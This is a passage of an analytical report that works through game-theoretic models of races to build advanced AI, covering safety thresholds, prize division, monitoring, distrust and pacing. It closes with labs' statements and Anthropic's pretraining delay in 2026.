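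More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is then more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also affects whether the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In an example with µ = 1.44 and a prize gap of 0.9, public information is safer than private when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. As *m* falls, states in a close public race raise their safety quickly because a slight lead no longer decides the race, while states that know only their own capability respond more slowly.

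For the µ and gap in the example, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent under both private and public information, so secrecy would have almost no advantage even in an extremely decisive race. The case for secrecy depends on a larger µ as well as a decisive race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with races from the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 was public knowledge. The United States was close behind, and the news led it to speed up a satellite programme it had not treated as urgent.

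These cases fit the theory only loosely. The missile race was dangerous mainly because it produced large arsenals, whereas the model concerns accidents with a new technology. The evidence on decisiveness is also weak. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, physicists still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project. But it had also entered the war by then, which would have made losing worse, however predictable the research had become.

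Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosing capabilities helps while progress is uncertain, and that hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger. They cited the excitement over large language models as an example of such hype, contrasting it with experts' belief that human-level AI was decades away. That example no longer holds up well, and if labs now see progress as fast and predictable, the case for disclosure under the same model is weaker than it was in 2023.

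### Testing the assumptions

In the abstract of the 2016 version in *AI & Society*, Armstrong and colleagues said their practical conclusions depended on the results holding up in more realistic models. Later work has changed several of the assumptions, with mixed findings.

In the original model, each lab chooses its level of safety once. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless explained the equilibrium as the end of a gradual process, in which each lab cuts its precautions a little, sees the others do the same, and cuts them again. But labs that can watch each other this way could also see when another lab stops cutting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while they earn profits that a disaster would end. When the danger is low the firms race, but when it is high enough, both can hold back without any agreement. The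 original model cannot produce this restraint, because no lab can respond to what another has done. Its results on information therefore cover only knowledge of what labs are able to do, and leave open whether it helps to see what they are actually doing.

Assuming that only the winner's safety counts may understate the danger of the race, because a losing lab can still cause an accident with a system it was testing or had already released. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and takes fewer precautions. Under their formula for the case without information, giving the two equal weight in a perfectly decisive race with µ = 1 raises the risk from 50 to 75 per cent at a prize gap of 1, and from zero to 25 per cent at a gap of 0.5. Narrowing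 the gap still reduces the risk but no longer eliminates it.

The model also assumes that any added safety slows a lab down. *Against racing to AGI* makes the same assumption central to its case against racing. There is some evidence that labs trade safety for speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points to the safety researchers who left OpenAI and other labs in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Their complaints show that people inside the labs saw a conflict, but not how much the missing precautions would have slowed development.

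Researchers have tried to measure a related effect, the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training, and treats it as a real possibility. The tax does not seem inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, finds that studies measure different parts of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and don't justify assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a method that adds synthetic texts to a model's training data and appears to have only a marginal effect on its general abilities.

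Safety can take time even when the alignment tax is low. A test score measures how capable the finished model is, but a race depends on when the model is finished. A lab can lose months to testing that doesn't change the score. Still, reducing how much safety slows labs would make a large difference in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If full precautions slowed labs half as much, labs without information would choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum. For two labs with µ = 1 and a winner-take-all prize, the risk would fall from 50 per cent to zero. For five labs it would fall only from 80 to 60 per cent, the same improvement as halving the prize gap would bring. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a later model of the trade-off between safety and performance, likewise warns that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

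## What changes when teams that finish together split the prize

Two labs almost never tie in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because their capabilities differ by chance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes equally able labs. Two labs that take the same precautions therefore always tie, so how they divide the prize matters a great deal. The model also includes the revenue that labs earn before anyone wins.

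### The race, round by round

A lab must complete *W* steps of development to win the prize *B*. A careful lab follows every precaution and completes one step per round. A reckless lab ignores precautions and completes *s* steps per round, where *s* is more than 1. With *W* = 100 and *s* = 1.5, the careful lab needs 100 rounds and the reckless one about 67.

In each round, the two labs split revenue *b* from their existing AI products in proportion to their speeds, and a careful lab pays *c* for its precautions. Han and colleagues set *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5 in most of their examples. With these values, two careful labs earn 1 each per round, and two reckless labs earn 2 each. When a careful lab races against a reckless one, the careful lab earns 0.6 and the reckless lab 2.4.

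The first lab to finish gets the whole prize, *B*, and labs that finish together split it equally. A lab that has been reckless throughout has probability *p* of suffering a setback, in which case it loses everything it has earned, including the prize. A lab that was reckless half the time runs half that risk. In the basic model, one lab's setback doesn't affect the other's earnings.

Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time counts for one and a half times as much, even if both labs are equally fast. Measuring payoffs this way makes sense for a firm that can start on its next product as soon as it finishes the last. It is less convincing for the race to AGI, which a lab may win only once.

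### How imitation selects a strategy

Han and colleagues don't assume that labs work out their best strategy. They simulate a population of 100 labs that race in pairs and copy whatever seems to succeed. From time to time a lab compares its average payoff *f* with the payoff *g* of another lab, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*g* − *f*)))

where *β* is the strength of imitation. At *β* = 0.1, a lab that sees another earning 10 more per round copies it 73 per cent of the time. Occasionally a lab also tries a strategy at random.

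If such experiments are rare, the whole population usually follows one strategy until another happens to spread to everyone. Labs are careful most of the time if carefulness is more likely to take over a reckless population than the reverse. In a large population, this happens when a careful lab does better on average than a reckless one against a rival that is equally likely to be either. Game theorists then call carefulness risk-dominant.

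Imitation plausibly describes how firms behave in an industry with many firms and frequent product launches, but AGI has only a few leading labs and no finished races to learn from. The same test is still useful for AGI because it shows which choice is better for a lab that has no idea whether its rival will be careful.

### The two thresholds

In a short race, the prize is much larger than the revenue. In Han and colleagues' example, *B* = 10,000 and *W* = 100, so a careful lab that wins alone gets 100 per round from the prize, compared with total revenue of 4. If we ignore revenue and costs, four payoffs remain, shown here as multiples of *B*/*W*.

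| | Rival is careful | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Lab is reckless** | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

Two careful labs do better than two reckless ones if 1/2 is more than (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

For carefulness to spread, the top row must add up to more than the bottom row. The top row adds up to 1/2 and the bottom row to 3(1 − *p*)*s*/2, so the condition is

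*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

With *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, labs earn more by being reckless, and recklessness spreads; above 0.78, the same is true of being careful. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where labs would be better off if all were careful, but imitation makes them reckless.

The dilemma changes partway through the zone, at *p* = 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67. Below that point, a lab does better by being reckless whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = 0.6, for example, a reckless lab gets 0.6 against a careful rival and 0.3 against a reckless one, while a careful lab gets 0.5 and 0. Above that point, a lab that was sure of its rival's care would be careful too. At *p* = 0.7, a reckless lab gets only 0.45 against a careful rival, less than the 0.5 it would get by being careful. Recklessness still spreads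 because a careful lab gets nothing if its rival turns out to be reckless, but credible assurances might be enough to keep both labs careful.

The lower threshold is probably too high for AGI because it is based only on the labs' own payoffs. At *p* = 0.3, two reckless labs each get slightly more than two careful ones (0.525 against 0.5), even though each reckless lab has a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The threshold would be lower if it included harm to outsiders. It would also be lower if the prize were worth the same whenever it arrived, because *s* would then drop out of the payoffs and the dilemma zone would run from 0 to 0.67.

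### Where the 3 comes from

A reckless lab wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a reckless one, for a total of 3/2. A careful lab wins half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one, for a total of 1/2. The 3 in the second threshold is the ratio of these two totals.

The effect of a tie on safety depends on how much each tied lab can expect to get, not on the split itself. Tossing a coin for the whole prize would give the labs the same average payoffs as splitting it. By this report's own calculation from the same payoffs, the second threshold would rise from 0.78 to 0.89 if a tie led to a price war that left each lab with 20 per cent of *B*. It would fall to 0.73 if customers wanted two suppliers and each tied lab could earn 70 per cent of *B*. The first threshold would stay at 0.33 in both cases.

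The zero in the table is also a harsh assumption, because it means a careful lab gets no prize even when its reckless rival wins and then suffers a setback. If the careful lab could carry on and collect the prize in that case, the second threshold would fall to 0.54.

### Giving the slower lab a share

A lab that comes second may still earn something. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models mostly assume winner-take-all races, whereas AI development is often closer to "winner-takes-most". Below, this report adds its own extension of Han and colleagues' model to cover that case.

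Suppose the slower lab gets a share *k* of *B* when it completes its own *W* steps, and the faster lab gets the rest. Against a reckless rival, a careful lab now gets *k* instead of 0. A reckless lab gets (1 − *p*)*s*(1 − *k*) against a careful one. Carefulness spreads if

1/2 + *k* > (1 − *p*)*s*(3/2 − *k*)

which gives

*p* > 1 − (1 + 2*k*) / (*s*(3 − 2*k*))

The first threshold stays at 0.33, because labs that are all careful or all reckless still tie. The table shows the second threshold for *s* = 1.5 under this arrangement and two others.

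| Division (faster/slower) | Slower lab paid when it finishes | Slower lab paid when the winner finishes | Slower lab paid when it finishes, unless the winner has a setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 90/10 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 75/25 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 60/40 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50/50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

If the slower lab receives its share when it finishes, equal shares eliminate the dilemma zone, because each lab gets half the prize whatever its rival does. Each lab then only has to weigh getting its half sooner against the danger of losing it, which is the same comparison that sets the first threshold. A small share for the slower lab has much less effect. Raising that share from zero to 10 per cent lowers the threshold by 0.06, while going from 40 to 50 per cent lowers it by 0.12.

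Paying the slower lab as soon as the winner finishes makes carefulness more attractive, because a careful lab then benefits when its rival hurries. A 60/40 division is enough to close the dilemma zone. The model also divides revenue this way, in proportion to the labs' speeds of 1.5 and 1. Equal shares encourage too much carefulness by the model's standard, because when *p* is between 0.17 and 0.33, carefulness spreads even though the labs would earn more if all were reckless. Doraszelski found a similar problem in patent races, where firms do too little research if losing pays too well.

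In the last column, the slower lab's share comes out of the winner's profits, so a setback would wipe out both. Even equal shares then leave a dilemma zone between 0.33 and 0.50. A market share that the slower lab earns itself would therefore do more for safety than a share of the same size promised by a reckless winner.

### More labs and shared disasters

With *N* labs, Han and colleagues find that the first threshold stays the same and the second becomes

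1 − 1 / (*NH*ₙ*s*)

where *H*ₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. A careful lab gets a share of the prize, 1/*N*, only if every other lab is careful too. A reckless lab shares the prize only with other reckless labs, so it gets all of it, a half, a third and so on, depending on how many there are. With two labs *NH*ₙ is 3, as before. With five it is about 11.4, which raises the second threshold to 0.94 at *s* = 1.5. The larger the group, the more likely it is to contain at least one reckless lab, and one is enough to deprive all the careful labs of the prize.

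Han and colleagues also consider disasters that cost a careful rival some or all of its earnings. In a short race this changes neither threshold, because a careful lab that faces a reckless one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left for a disaster to destroy. If the careful lab received a share of the prize despite being slower, it would have more to lose. If a disaster destroyed that whole share, the second threshold would be the one in the last column of the table above.

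Their version leaves out part of the shared danger. When both labs are reckless, each keeps its earnings with probability 1 − *p*, whether or not its rival has a disaster. If either lab's disaster instead ruined both, and the two risks were independent, two reckless labs would keep their earnings with probability (1 − *p*)². At *s* = 1.5, the dilemma zone would then run from 0.18 to 0.71 instead of from 0.33 to 0.78. Carefulness would spread at somewhat lower levels of danger, but the zone would be wider.

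### Unequal connections and sanctions

In the original simulations, any lab can race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed up to about a thousand labs on networks, where each lab races against and copies only its neighbours. Arranging the labs in a grid, with four neighbours each, made almost no difference. On networks where a few labs have far more connections than the rest, recklessness became much less common in short races, though the dilemma did not disappear.

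Hubs tended to be careful in short races when being careful was better for everyone, probably because a hub's neighbours copy it, so it ends up facing its own strategy. At *s* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.5, a careful hub surrounded by careful labs gets 0.5 from each race, while a reckless hub surrounded by reckless labs gets 0.375. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made a few hubs permanently careful, many of the other labs became careful too.

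The result depends on hubs adding up their earnings from many races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each lab's earnings by its number of neighbours, the networks behaved much like the grid. The leading AGI labs all compete with one another, so the original model may describe them better than a network with hubs. The network results seem more relevant to the wider industry, where some firms compete in many markets and others in only one.

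Another way to protect careful labs is to let them slow down reckless rivals, for example by refusing to work with them or reporting them to the authorities. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a careful lab that does this but slows itself down by the same amount. If the sanction is severe enough to stop both labs, the second threshold falls to 1 − 1/*s*, and the dilemma zone disappears. The reckless lab can no longer take the prize from the careful one, though the careful lab doesn't get it either. Where the danger is low, the same sanctions can hold back development that is beneficial under the model's assumptions.

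Careful labs can instead reward each other with help that speeds up their work, and the 2020 paper finds that this avoids over-regulation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) adds another option, in which two labs promise each other to be careful and face punishment if they break the promise.

### Copying a rival

*To regulate or not* also includes a conditional lab, which is careful in the first round and then copies what its rival did in the round before. This strategy does not help in a short race, though it sustains cooperation in many repeated games. The one careful round puts the conditional lab behind a reckless rival, and it never catches up, so the reckless lab gets the whole prize.

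With *W* = 100 and *s* = 1.5, the conditional lab finishes only a third of a round after its reckless rival, and both finish in round 67 when counted in whole rounds. If this near-tie counted as a tie, the conditional lab would get half the prize, subject to almost the same risk of a setback. Carefulness would then spread whenever *p* exceeded 1 − 1/*s*, so the dilemma zone would close without any payment to a clear loser. Conditional restraint therefore fails in the short race as much because a tiny lead decides who gets the prize as because of the prize's size.

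A lab can also avoid the slow start by opening recklessly and then copying its rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, included this strategy in a theoretical model alongside their experiment on a version of the same race. When success strongly drives imitation in the model, unconditional recklessness prevails at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, copying after a reckless start at 60 per cent, and copying after a careful start at 90 per cent. If both labs start recklessly and then copy, they never slow down, because each keeps repeating the other's reckless move.

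### When revenue outweighs the prize

In a long race the prize is so distant that the revenue from each round, *b*, matters more than the prize per round, *B*/*W*. With *B* = 10,000 and *b* = 4, the two are equal at *W* = 2,500. Han and colleagues' main example of a long race has a million steps, so the prize is worth only 0.01 per round.

A careful lab then loses very little by missing the prize, and it still earns 0.6 per round against a reckless rival. If labs are either always careful or always reckless, carefulness is better for both when *p* exceeds 0.50 and spreads when *p* exceeds 0.64. The dilemma zone between these values is less than a third as wide as in the short race. At *W* = 2,500, the zone runs from 0.40 to 0.73, and doubling the prize widens it to 0.38 to 0.75. A larger prize therefore widens the dilemma zone while revenue still matters, but has no further effect once the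 prize is much larger than revenue.

Conditional labs also do much better in a long race, because one slow round hardly affects their result. Han and colleagues calculate that the conditional strategy beats recklessness when *p* exceeds 0.25. However, their formula leaves out the risk of setbacks for a conditional lab that copies a reckless rival, even though that lab is then reckless in almost every round. If both labs face the same risk, the threshold rises to 0.50, which is also the point where carefulness becomes better for both.

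Monitoring matters more in long races too. In any round of Han and colleagues' model, customers may find out that a lab has been reckless. The lab then earns nothing that round, and a careful rival gets all the revenue. In a short race, this loss is trivial compared with the prize. In a long race, a 50 per cent chance of detection makes carefulness spread at any level of danger, even though the labs would earn more by being reckless when *p* is below 0.33. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. That advice depends on counting only the labs' earnings, and it would be hard to defend if a setback could seriously harm anyone else.

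The same prize can produce either kind of race, depending on how far away labs think it is. A lab that expects AGI after thousands more steps has good reason to protect its current revenue and reputation. If it comes to believe only a hundred steps remain, the prize outweighs both, and it has little to lose if it is found out.

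## The case that labs will stop if they can see their rivals stop

In the upper part of Han and colleagues' dilemma zone, a lab would be careful if it were sure its rival would be too. Some writers think the whole race to AGI works this way. In their view, labs race mainly because they can't be sure that others would hold back, so the remedy is to give labs that assurance.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

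Suppose two labs each decide whether to build AGI or hold back. If neither builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. If either lab builds it, a catastrophe occurs with probability *p* and each lab loses *D*. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the loser loses *L*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one lab's average payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
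| **Lab holds back** | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*L* − *pD* |
| **Lab builds** | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2 − *pD* |

When the rival holds back, building pays only if (1 − *p*)*W* is more than *pD*. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

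Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, provided that losing is at least as bad as winning is good. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Each hunter prefers to go after the stag, but only if the other does too. Similarly, a lab does best to stop if its rival stops. If its rival builds, the lab does best to build too, because the danger is there either way and building at least gives it a chance of winning.

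The loser's loss, *L*, does not affect the threshold, because neither lab loses the race if both hold back. But it does affect how much a lab must trust its rival before holding back is the better choice. Suppose *W* = *L* = 1 and *D* = 9. At a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe, a lab does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is at least 81 per cent likely to do the same. At a 20 per cent risk, 44 per cent is enough. If *L* were 0, the two figures would be 69 and 29 per cent. Reducing the loser's loss therefore lowers the trust needed for restraint, but doesn't make restraint more stable between labs that already trust each other.

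The size of the prize matters here too, because a lab can lose more than the prize in a catastrophe. If *D* includes the lives of the people deciding and everyone they know, it doesn't grow with *W*, so halving *W* in the example lowers the threshold from 10 to about 5 per cent.

The argument depends on the ratio of *D* to *W*, which is a matter of judgement. Someone who expects AGI to cure ageing in their own lifetime may put *W* very high. The two sides also need to agree roughly about the danger. If *D* is nine times *W*, a state that puts the risk at 5 per cent will build regardless of what its rival does, and a rival that puts it at 20 per cent will then build too.

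### When one side is certain to build AGI

Holding back in this game means giving up AGI altogether. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, instead assumes that one of two countries will certainly build it. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a less than even chance, *x*, of being first.

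Despite the title, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Otherwise it is a coordination game, in which two cautious countries have no reason to accelerate. Suppose *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 15. With a 100/0 split of the prize, a country gains 20 by accelerating against a cautious rival, which is more than *c*, so it accelerates. With a 75/25 split, it gains only 10, which is less than *c*, so mutual caution is stable. Under these assumptions, the prize gap determines which game the countries are playing.

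In this model, a country's best reply to a rival that accelerates is always to accelerate too, partly because the danger, *c*, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the danger grew with each country that accelerated.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and a country that sees its rival accelerate does the same from then on. With the 100/0 division, *c* at only 5 and no income before AGI arrives, two cautious countries can expect 50 each. In a single round, a country that accelerates can expect 65, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, it can expect only 47, because its rival will probably catch up before AGI arrives. Once that chance exceeds 25 per cent, accelerating becomes the better choice again.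 Seeing what a rival does can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, but only if the response comes well before AGI does. They conclude that shared fear of a catastrophe is not enough unless each side can verify what the other is doing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence. In its model, a country that pauses runs no risk of catastrophe, while one that races runs a 15 per cent risk if it wins. A pausing country can still win, so "pausing" is closer to RAND's baseline than to giving up the technology. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

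The paper's formulas give two thresholds for two equally capable countries in a winner-take-all race with a fairly predictable outcome. Mutual pausing is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but a country will pause while its rival races only once that ratio reaches 8.9. Between these thresholds, both countries would rather pause but neither will do so alone, a situation the paper calls the world of Trust. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, the thresholds fall to 0.3 and 3.9.

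A large lead creates a different problem. When one country's lead is twice what the other could gain by racing, the leader pauses however bad a catastrophe would be, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard still races unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Seeing the leader pause doesn't reassure the laggard into pausing too, because the pause gives it a chance to win.

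The paper argues that concern about superintelligence is rising, citing opinion polls, experts' open letters and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Such concern is weak evidence about the thresholds, which depend on how leaders weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND modeling paper, also finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

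### How far labs go when they can see each other

These models show whether labs will stop, but not when. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms each develop at full speed until they stop for good. The hazard depends only on the leader's technology, so a follower adds no danger by catching up. The hazard falls to zero once both firms have stopped, but they keep earning profits from what they have built.

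Fudenberg and Koh show that, in every equilibrium, neither of two competing firms goes past the point at which, if its rival stood still, it would lose more to the danger of going further than it would gain in profit. If firm A stops there, firm B sees that its rival is standing still, so it stops too. A therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. They show that the argument extends to more than two firms.

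In one of their examples, a firm's prize grows at rate *β* with its own technology, and its share of the prize depends on its lead. The steepness of the prize, *γ*, measures how strongly: it is contest sensitivity applied to a lead in technology. The hazard starts at *λ*₀ and grows at rate *κ*. The ceiling is

(1/*κ*) log((*β* + *γ*/2) / *λ*₀)

where log is the natural logarithm. The term *γ*/2 is the proportional gain in a firm's share when it edges ahead from a tie. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's values of *β* = 0.3, *κ* = 0.4 and *λ*₀ = 0.2. The floor is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, and the leader always gets at least that far.

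| Steepness (*γ*) | Share of a firm that leads by one unit | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |

The last column, which comes from adding up the hazard along the way, shows that a ceiling can still leave a high risk of disaster. Two firms that could sign a binding agreement to stop together would stop at 1.0 however steep the prize, because neither gains any share when both advance. Perfect visibility at *γ* = 1 only guarantees that they stop by 3.5, by which time a disaster has probably happened. With a steeper prize, they may stop before the ceiling. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot, one firm stops early and the other continues for a while when *γ* is above about 1.8.

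The result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. For models that stay dangerous in use, as Gan assumes, Fudenberg and Koh derive a different rule, in which a firm compares its gain from advancing with the growth of the hazard rather than its level. Under that rule, firms with the numbers in the table would never stop at *γ* = 1 or 2, because a firm that already faces a severe risk has little future left to protect.

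### Slow news and distrust

When a lab stops, its rival usually can't see this at once. Until it does, the rival keeps advancing, takes market share and prolongs the danger. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, because neither would gain by stopping first. If the delay is shorter, every equilibrium eventually ends in a stop, but the firms overshoot the ceiling because each would like the other to stop first. Under some further conditions, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

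In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, endless racing is an equilibrium only if news is delayed by more than 15 units of time. That is a very long delay, because disaster comes after one unit on average if the firms keep going. But the threshold falls to 1.5 units if the firms are more impatient, with a discount rate of 1 instead of 0.1.

Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be of a kind that never stops, whatever it sees. In the same example, with news taking two units of time on average, the outcome depends on the chance that a rival is willing to stop at all:

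- Below about 9 per cent, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Above 17 per cent, a firm will stop first if its rival otherwise seems likely to hold out. At 50 per cent, two willing firms race forever at most 4 per cent of the time.

These figures are low because, in the example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. A lab will risk stopping, even if it doubts that its rival will stop too, when the alternative is almost certain ruin. A lab that considered the danger moderate would need to be much more confident that its rival would stop.

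Faster news can also make stopping harder before it makes it easier. Two firms might plan to stop on the same day, each trusting the other to do it. If news is quick, a firm loses little by waiting for confirmation that its rival has stopped. When both firms wait, the plan fails. If the chance that a rival is willing to stop is 8 per cent, the joint stop works only when the delay is longer than about 2.3 units. A firm becomes ready to stop first only when the delay is below about 0.6.

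States may not be able to get reliable information about each other's AI. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that inspectors can recognize, but military and civilian AI are often the same, and inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Such standards might help with weapons, but the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's models comes from a general system that a company may be building for its ordinary customers.

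### Slowing down instead of stopping

No lab has to stop permanently, and a threat to resume may be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm is ahead of safety research. Racing means going at speed 1, and pacing means staying level with safety research by going at speed *g*.

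Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and *b* the smaller rate at which they shrink as its rival advances. When the hazard above the safety line is constant, two cutoffs determine what can happen:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the firms can race forever but can't sustain pacing.
- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)*a*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
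- If it is above (1 − *g*)*a*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below the first, the danger is smaller than what both firms gain by racing together, so either firm would rather race than pace, and no promise can hold. Above the second, the danger is greater than what a firm gives up by slowing down alone, so a firm that is ahead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

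A steeper prize raises only the upper cutoff. Near a tie in the contest example above, *a* corresponds to *β* + *γ*/2 and *b* to *γ*/2. With *β* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, the lower cutoff is 0.15 at any steepness, while the upper one rises from 0.15 at *γ* = 0 to 0.40 at *γ* = 1 and 0.65 at *γ* = 2. In this approximation, a prize that depends more on the lead widens the range of dangers in which the outcome depends on what each lab expects the other to do, but it does not make pacing impossible.

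Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because a firm gains less by running ahead of a safety line that is moving quickly. At *g* = 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard grows with the distance above the line, since a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

These results assume that each firm can see the other's current capabilities. Labs often use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can never close. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, and how short depends heavily on the danger. With the same *a*, *b* and *g*, and a discount rate of 3, pacing can survive a lag of at most 0.09 units of time at a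 hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a lab could shorten the lag by reporting on its unreleased models. Amodei included such evaluators in the legislative principles of his November 2026 essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Evaluators can shorten the lag only if rivals learn enough from their reports to notice that the lab has changed speed.

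### What labs said and did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked if he would advocate a pause that every competitor joined. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These are the preferences of players in a stag hunt, but they are easy to state because neither man expected to have to act on them soon.

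In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by lab employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which it said the world still lacked. After Amodei called for pacing in September, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for anyone else. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies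 are rarely more than a few months apart.

A delay reassures rivals only if it sets the lab back significantly, because a lab that meant to keep racing could easily accept a small setback. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but one delay doesn't show whether Anthropic would hold back again when more was at stake. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough.

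Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to do AI research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are small because companies would continue their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

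Amodei and his critics disagree about what restraint is supposed to achieve. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wants an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This is a strategy for a stag hunt, with a fallback if the other side doesn't cooperate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so restraint by one country could not be enough.

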